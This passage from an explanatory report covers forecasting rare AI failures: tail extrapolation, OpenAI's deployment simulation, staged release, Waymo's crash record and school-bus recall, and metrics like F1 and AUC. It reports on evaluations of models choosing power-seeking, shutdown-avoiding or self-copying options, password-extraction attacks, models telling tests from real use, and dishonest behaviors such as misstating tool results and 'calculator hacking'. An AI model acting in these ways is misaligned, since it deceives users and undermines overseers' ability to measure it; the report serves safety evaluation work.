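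The probability of one exact sentence is only a stand-in for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can word the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers per request and counting any that contained a key term. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

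This experiment is more realistic, but 500 answers are too few to measure a probability of one in a million, so it provides little information about requests that almost never work. Importance sampling could estimate these small probabilities. Angell and colleagues propose using their more precise estimates as inputs to this kind of forecast, as does *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

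Jones and colleagues also tried inputs that nobody had designed to cause harm. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to act as a sales or medical assistant, for example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Their forecast of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

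Another experiment tested whether the forecasts were good enough to base a decision on. Researchers used them to predict which of two models, one cheap and one expensive, would write the more effective harmful request for the same budget. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. Accuracy was 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

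### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why these forecasts miss. They show that the forecast score minus the highest score that actually occurs is approximately

rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term comes from chance. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as coming from about a one-in-1,000 input, but that input might be one in 300 or one in 5,000. On average, the forecast is too high because the top inputs are somewhat rarer, on a logarithmic scale, than the method assumes. For a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast matches what one would expect from a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This bias grows as the method extrapolates further. Jones and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in their experiment with the two request-writing models. Schwarzer and Niekum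 derive a correction for the average bias, but it does not remove the random scatter.

The curvature term appears when the tail curves. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

The occupancy term is the most dangerous because it only ever makes the forecast too low. It appears when a rare kind of input is missing from the test but present in use. If a fraction ε of inputs are of this kind, the probability that a test of M inputs has none while a deployment of N has at least one is

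(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose, in the earlier example, one input in 10,000 is written in an unusual style that makes the model fail half the time. A deployment of 100,000 inputs will almost certainly contain some of these, but a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. If the test contains none, the tester would still forecast a worst-query risk of 0.017, when the true risk is at least 0.5, and a failure rate of 1.3 in a million, when the true rate is about 51 in a million. If each failure causes a loss of a million units, she would expect to lose 1.3 units per case and actually lose about 51.

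As with average costs, a better formula can't solve this problem, because a system without the weakness could produce the same test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that neither fitting a more flexible curve nor correcting the forecast by its past errors helps, unless the scores of common inputs happen to predict those of the rare ones.

They also found serious underestimates on real prompts, using ones marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the maximum for 2,050 others. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although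 the second set was only about eight times as large.

This result makes it hard to rely on the 34% rate of underestimates in the earlier experiments. In each experiment, one language model wrote the requests on one topic from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than requests from real people. The new evidence is also limited, since it comes from a single collection of prompts and uses a narrow measure of harm. But a shortfall for eleven models is unlikely to be due to chance.

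### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model, since a better forecaster can't detect a kind of input that is missing from the test. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part, which stands in for the test, and a large part, which stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small part, measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

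A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore lets a score influence training only in the direction that would lower that score.

They tried this on a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, is given a secret password and told never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Training directly against leaks, correcting the forecast afterwards, or doing both reduced the squared error by less than a factor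 of six.

However, both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an accurate forecast of such an unlikely event has little practical use. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers also corrected both forecasts for their past errors, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

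A gentler version of the method may be more useful. It keeps the scores near their original values and mainly straightens the tail. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out from training. In the example with the large error, the forecast had been 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, and the gentler version brought it to within 0.3. Over many random splits of the same prompts, the typical error fell from 1.5 to 0.64 orders of magnitude, so forecasts were still typically off by a factor of about four.

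The training can also go wrong. In the first attempts on the toxic prompts, the models' replies collapsed because the penalty meant to preserve normal behavior applied to the wrong token. Even in the later, successful runs, some prompts in every held-out set became riskier, by up to a factor of ten.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. A model that learns not to begin its reply with the password might reveal it a sentence later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained versions never leaked it.

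The method's main limitation is that it needs examples of the rare inputs for training. The training sets included the optimized attacks and the trap-filled layouts, so the model learned to behave predictably on kinds of input that the researchers already had. The method can make a small test more informative about those kinds, which would help a developer who has to repeat the test often, but it offers no assurance about kinds that nobody has collected.

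### When to trust the line

The best support for extrapolation is a successful forecast at a smaller scale. A developer with 100,000 test inputs can fit the line to a random 1,000, predict the highest risk among the other 99,000, and repeat this with new samples. If these forecasts fail, she has no reason to trust a forecast for ten million inputs. If they succeed, she has some evidence that the line can be extended a hundredfold, but a kind of input that occurs once in a million will probably be missing from her 100,000 test inputs.

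A forecast's measured accuracy can depend on how the evaluator splits the inputs. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every input in the second group had a close variant in the first. Holding out whole requests or topics would show whether the forecast also works on unfamiliar inputs.

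She can also fit the line to the top 20 or 50 scores instead of the top ten. If the forecast changes by much more than chance would explain, the tail is probably curved. Reading the ten highest-scoring inputs also helps. If nine are alike and the top one is different, it may be the first example of a rare kind, and the forecast will depend heavily on whether the test included it. For the line to describe that kind properly, all ten top scores should come from it. If the kind makes up one input in 10,000, getting those ten scores takes well over 100,000 test inputs.

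She can also check the line's predictions against ordinary use. In the worked example, the line predicts that an input that causes the failure at least half the time should occur about once in 2.4 billion inputs. If one turns up among the first few thousand user requests, the line is almost certainly wrong. An input that a red team found is weaker evidence, because users may never send anything like it.

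Another reason for caution is how far the forecast must extend beyond the test. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the ten highest scores cover only one factor of ten in rarity, from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Forecasting for a billion inputs means extending the line by six more factors of ten. Each one adds kinds of input that are ten times rarer, and the test contains no information about them. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three factors of ten. They argue that going further takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which is true of the plot but does not account for the rarer inputs.

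A high forecast is therefore more trustworthy than a low one. It is based on near misses that the tester has measured, and she can examine those inputs and test more like them. A low forecast is reliable only if the test also covers every dangerous kind of input, which the scores can't show. For an error that would be very harmful, she needs separate evidence about what users will send. Replaying past conversations can provide some of it, although Eshra and colleagues note that this method also loses resolution when the events are rare enough.

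## Replaying real use before release and counting errors after it

Before a company that already runs a popular chatbot releases a new model, it can replay old user conversations to see how the new model would have replied. After the release, it can count the errors that occur. Both methods sample real use, so they avoid the invented prompts that made several of the rates above hard to interpret.

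### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw past conversations at random from the current model's traffic and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
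4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind and measure the share of replies that it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

Freezing the graders in step 4 prevents researchers from changing the definition of a failure once they know the outcome. It also means they are forecasting what the graders will flag, so an error that the graders miss both before and after release does not count against the forecast.

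The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Some involved forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers left out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

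Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of standard evaluation transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

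OpenAI's usual safety tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these hand-picked hard prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content, using each method to predict whether a behavior would become more or less common in the next model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

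The hard prompts gave the wrong result six times, and three of those involved extremist content. No model produced any extremist content in response to the prompts, so the test showed no difference each time, while the rate in real use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

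The researchers also preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, publishing them before looking at the outcomes. The first was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than the hard prompts would. It did (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised the simulation's forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

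Five of the 20 behaviors show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
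| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their reply-generating software differed from the version customers used, and they have since changed it. They calculate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, but only forecasts for later releases can test whether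 the change worked.

The reported correlation between forecast and real rates over three releases is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Common behaviors tend to stay common, so a forecast that assumes no change can also have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The simulation came within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 behaviors, and the no-change forecast did so for 13. The simulation's five largest errors were all underestimates, which are worse than overestimates for a company deciding whether to release a model.

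Still, a forecast of no change cannot warn of a change. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than that forecast did for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation can also reveal new behaviors. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a simulation of that release and found it would have exposed the problem beforehand.

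### Why the rarest errors stay unmeasured

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misbehavior at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The audit found none. The 0.003% comes from the size of the sample, which was about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behavior that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which

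P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

The solution is θ ≈ 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. At that rate the behavior would occur 20 times on average, and rarely fewer than ten. A behavior just below the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

That sample was taken after the release. The study based its forecast for GPT-5.4 on about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic. By the same calculation, an audit of that many replies could reliably detect only behaviors that occur at least once in 10,000. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, calculator hacking would appear in about three replies in a sample of that size.

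An error that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 93% chance of not appearing in a sample of 700,000. Detecting it by the researchers' standard would take about 200 million conversations, even though the replayed inputs are about as representative as test inputs can be. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably miss such errors and suggest importance sampling as a remedy. They add that even this would fail if a new model can do things that nobody asked the old one to do, because the old conversations would not trigger the error.

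Replay is also harder when a model takes actions as well as writing text. If the new model runs a different command from the old one, the old transcript does not show what would have happened next. Running the command on a live system could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the response to each command. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the second model had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%. But a realistic response can still be wrong about what the command would have done.

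*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler way of testing at Nubank, a digital bank. The bank's developers run simulated customer conversations in batches of 100 and give the agent made-up responses from any tool that would change something. These tests have caught failed tool calls before they reached customers, but they don't test the tools' real side effects. A batch of 100 with no failures also rules out only failure rates above 3%.

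### Staged release

Some errors will therefore appear first in real use. In a staged release, a company gives the new system to a small share of users, counts the errors and expands the release if the count is acceptable. Statistically, this is more i.i.d. testing, with the advantage of real users and tools. If a stage has no failures, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of uses in that stage. At that rate, the next stage would have about 30 failures if it were ten times as large, but only about six if it were twice as large.

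Every failure in this kind of test harms somebody. Suppose the company halts the release when it learns of a failure. Let p be the failure rate, c the cost of each failure, s the share of failures that the company hears about, and d the number of cases the system handles between the first report and the halt. On average, 1/s failures occur up to and including the first reported one, and another pd before the halt. The expected harm is therefore

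c × (1/s + pd)

Suppose an error occurs once in a million cases, the company learns of one in ten failures, and it needs 40 days to respond after the first report. If the full service handles a million cases a day, the error will cause about 10 failures before the first report and 40 more during the response. Restricting the release to 1% of the traffic would cut the failures during the response to about 0.4, but there would still be about 10 before the first report. That report comes after ten million cases on average, so it would take 1,000 days to arrive instead of ten. A two-week trial at 1% would have only about a 1% chance of producing a report.

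The first term, c/s, does not depend on the size of the stage. Even if the company hears about every failure, it learns of an error only after the error has caused at least one. That is acceptable when the failure is a garbled answer, but not when it kills someone.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis show how this works with a dangerous product. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024.

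By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles. By its own count, its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo also counted 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

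An outside check gave a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

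Part of the gap in injuries is because nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars cannot account for most of the difference in crashes, and Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which do not depend on having passengers, fell by a similar amount. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have lower rates of crashes and injuries than the average human driver in these areas.

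The evidence is much weaker for deaths. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. One or none would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly. Two would be weaker evidence, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. It has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure requires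 that there be no deaths and assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and each new version can introduce an error that could not have appeared in the earlier miles.

### The school-bus recall

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. When a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Every US state requires drivers to wait. Waymo described the error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

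Waymo installed the software on most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on September 22. In October its engineers noticed that such incidents were increasing and found the cause. They installed a fix on the affected cars in stages between November 5 and 17. In December Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

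NHTSA estimated that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, so Waymo received roughly one every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile test drive would have had a 92% chance of producing no citations.

A test that concentrated on school buses could have been far more efficient. Waymo says its cars encounter them thousands of times a week. If the number is 3,000, there was one citation for every 1,800 encounters. A simulation of 10,000 encounters would then probably have shown several violations, if it reproduced the traffic realistically.

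Because nobody was hit, these incidents don't add to a crash count, however dangerous they were. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that when CBS News asked about the investigation in December 2025, Waymo cited its average record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. Even if that figure is correct, parents can't use it to judge whether the cars would stop for a school bus.

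There is a reasonable case for looking at the average. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles, not on one viral video. Waymo also notes that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals don't show which is more likely to pass a school bus illegally unless we also know how often each encounters one.

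Adkins makes a good argument against banning the cars, but the Austin school district had asked only that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Because the cars are safer on average, pausing them for only a few hours a day would have kept most of their safety benefit, although human drivers, who also pass buses, would have taken over some of the trips.

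The violations continued after the fix, and the Austin district had counted 23 by late January, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

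In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 17, 2025. The fix may still have lowered the rate of incidents, because the fault had been on the road for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was much longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time.

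Waymo has since reported other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that may drive into freeway construction zones at speed. Neither crash comparison above includes freeways, so they could not have revealed the construction-zone fault even if it had caused many crashes.

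### Who can check the numbers

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of cases, and the company usually has both numbers. US regulators require driverless-car companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors.

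Counting the crashes was also laborious. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports, which described only 977 separate incidents. They had to judge the severity of each crash from written accounts, nearly all of which companies had partly redacted. They think this method will become unworkable as fleets grow. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage and crash list and repeat its calculations, but the crash list does not show how often its cars passed a school bus.

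The public depended on Austin's school bus cameras, rather than Waymo's own, for evidence of errors after release. The school district used the recordings to show that violations were continuing after the fix. NHTSA's investigation began with media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency then formally demanded information from Waymo.

Outsiders cannot observe private conversations with a chatbot. Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation on WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons. An outside researcher can therefore make a rough forecast for a new model, but checking it requires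 the rate of misbehavior in real use, which only OpenAI can measure for ChatGPT.

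## How accuracy, F1 and AUC weigh different errors

A company that knows exactly how often each error occurs still has to decide how much each one matters. Many AI systems make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to warn a doctor about a patient or block a payment. They can miss a case they should have flagged, or raise a false alarm about one they should have left alone. Any metric that combines misses and false alarms into one score gives each a relative weight, and people who use the metric often don't know what those weights are.

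### Two models on the same test

Suppose a tester has 10,000 cases, and 100 of them are positive, meaning the condition to be detected is present. The base rate is therefore 1%. She runs two models and counts each combination of decision and true state in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases flagged (true positives, TP) | 40 | 90 |
| Positive cases missed (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 10 |
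| Negative cases flagged (false positives, FP) | 20 | 290 |
| Negative cases left alone (true negatives, TN) | 9,880 | 9,610 |

From these counts she can calculate precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Metric | Formula | Model A | Model B |
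|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 66.7% | 23.7% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 40% | 90% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Model A does better than Model B on every measure except recall. Model B is less accurate than a program that never flags anything, which would be right 99.0% of the time.

Now suppose a miss costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 1. The cost matrix is

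| | Case is positive | Case is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flag it | 0 | 1 |
| Leave it alone | 100 | 0 |

Model A's errors cost 60 × 100 + 20 = 6,020 units, and model B's errors cost 10 × 100 + 290 = 1,290. Never flagging anything would cost 10,000.

The ranking depends on how many false alarms a miss is worth. If that number is m, the two models cost the same when

60m + 20 = 10m + 290

which gives m = 5.4. Above that, B is cheaper, and below it, A is. The tester doesn't need to know the exact cost of a miss to choose between these models, only whether it is more or less than 5.4 false alarms.

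### Mistakes in a cost matrix

Cost matrices are easy to get wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example from a well-known dataset of German loan applications. The matrix published with the data assigns a cost of 5 units to lending to someone who defaults, 1 unit to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry.

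He checks this by adding up the bank's gains and losses. If the bank makes each of the four possible decisions once, it gains 1 unit on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a total of −4. If it makes four good loans, it gains 4. The difference is 8 units, but the published matrix gives 6.

A bank that used the faulty matrix would still approve the right applicants, because each decision depends only on the difference between lending and refusing. That difference is 5 units for a defaulter and 1 for a good customer in either version. The bank would get wrong results if it used the matrix to compare groups of customers, because the matrix leaves out the profit on good loans. Assigning zero to every correct answer is therefore safe when comparing two models on the same cases, but it can mislead when the cases differ.

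### The threshold that minimizes expected cost

Most models don't produce a yes or no directly. They estimate a probability p that the case is positive, and the developer picks a decision threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the case is negative. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

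(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives Elkan's threshold:

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the system should raise an alarm even when a case is 98% likely to be negative. The best threshold is 0.5 only when the two costs are equal, but many programs use 0.5 by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the manual for the machine learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably not the best choice for the task.

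Models A and B could be the same model with two thresholds. Lowering the threshold from A's to B's would flag 320 more cases, 50 of them positive and 270 negative. About 15.6% of the extra cases are positive, which matches the threshold the formula gives when a miss is as bad as 5.4 false alarms.

The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment of x dollars earns 2% of x if it is legitimate and loses all of x if it is fraudulent. The bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. If the bank applied one threshold to all payments, it would refuse too many small ones or approve too many large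 ones.

Developers often try to account for costs earlier, by changing the mix of training examples. Elkan shows that if a learning method aims for a threshold of 0.5, the developer should multiply the number of negative examples by c_FP/c_FN, which here means keeping one in 100. But he argues that this has little effect on the two standard kinds of method he examined, and recommends training on the original data and applying the cost-based threshold afterwards. Autor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unequal weights in training.

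The threshold formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the cases the model gives a 1% probability are positive. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple method, tends to give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1 even when it ranks the cases correctly. When probabilities are not calibrated, a developer can instead try different thresholds on held-out data and use the one with the lowest total cost.

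### The case against accuracy

Accuracy weights all errors equally, and it also depends on the share of positive cases in the test. If few cases are positive, misses can lower the score only slightly. In *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) argued against the common practice of comparing learning methods by accuracy. They compared standard methods on standard data sets and concluded that the results cast doubt on studies that rely on accuracy.

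They recommended ROC curves instead. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate (another name for recall) against the false positive rate (the share of negative cases that the model flags) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. On this plot, model A sits at a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, and model B at 90% and 2.9%. If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is the better choice whatever the costs and the base rate. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, quotes their finding that a single method dominated all the others in this way on only one of ten data sets. On the other nine, the best method could change with the costs, so it could not be chosen by accuracy alone.

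Accuracy is a sensible metric when the two kinds of error are about equally bad, as they might be for a program that sorts photos of cats from photos of dogs. Hand objects that people weight the two errors equally because it is convenient, without thinking about how serious each one is.

### F1 changes its weights with the score

F1 is a popular alternative for rare conditions because it leaves out true negatives, so the thousands of easy cases a model correctly leaves unflagged don't raise its score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A Harvey Mudd College lecture gives the example of a model that flags every case when positives are extremely rare. Its recall is 1 and its precision is nearly 0, so their ordinary average would be about 0.5, but its F1 is close to 0.

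The exchange rate in F1 is harder to see. For a fixed set of test cases, a little calculus shows that avoiding one miss raises F1 by about as much as avoiding

(TP + FN + FP) / TP = 2/F1 − 1

false alarms. For model A, with an F1 of 0.50, a miss is worth 3 false alarms. For model B, with an F1 of 0.375, it is worth about 4.3. At an F1 of 0.9, it is worth only 1.2. The harm from a missed tumor does not depend on how good the model is, but its weight in F1 does.

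This makes F1 a poor guide when misses are very costly. F1 gives a miss the weight of 100 false alarms only when the model's F1 is about 0.02. Putting the exchange rate into Elkan's formula also shows that the threshold that maximizes F1 equals half the maximum F1, if the probabilities are calibrated. A developer who tunes a good model to maximize F1 might therefore choose a threshold of 0.4 when the right threshold for the costs is 0.01.

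### What AUC measures

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If A and B are the same model with different thresholds, they have the same AUC, even though one's errors cost almost five times as much as the other's.

Two models with equal AUCs can also suit different purposes. In a test set of 100 positive and 9,900 negative cases, model C might rank 98 positives above every negative and the other two below every negative. Model D might rank 198 negatives above every positive and the rest below. Both have an AUC of 0.98. With the best threshold for each, C has two misses and no false alarms, while D has 198 false alarms and no misses. If one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, C's errors are equivalent to 20 false alarms and D's to 198. If one miss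 is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, C's errors are equivalent to 2,000 and D's still to 198.

People often defend AUC on the grounds that it averages over all possible thresholds and so doesn't commit them to any particular costs. Hand's 2009 paper asked what costs this average implies. Suppose a user knows the cost ratio, picks the best threshold for it and records the resulting loss. She repeats this for every possible ratio and averages the losses, giving more weight to the ratios that she considers more likely. If b is the base rate and the two costs add up to 2, Hand's result is that AUC corresponds to an average loss of

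4b(1 − b)(1 − AUC)

but only for one particular set of weights, which depends on how the model's own scores are distributed. Two models therefore get different weights. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimeters, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone. In one of his artificial examples, two models both have an AUC of 0.75. The first model's AUC puts about 70% of the weight on the two errors being equally serious, and the second model's puts none there.

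Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same weights for every model. On a small set of bank customers, one model had a higher AUC than another (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models were barely better than guessing, and Hand gave no margin of error, so the example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not that they often do so when it matters.

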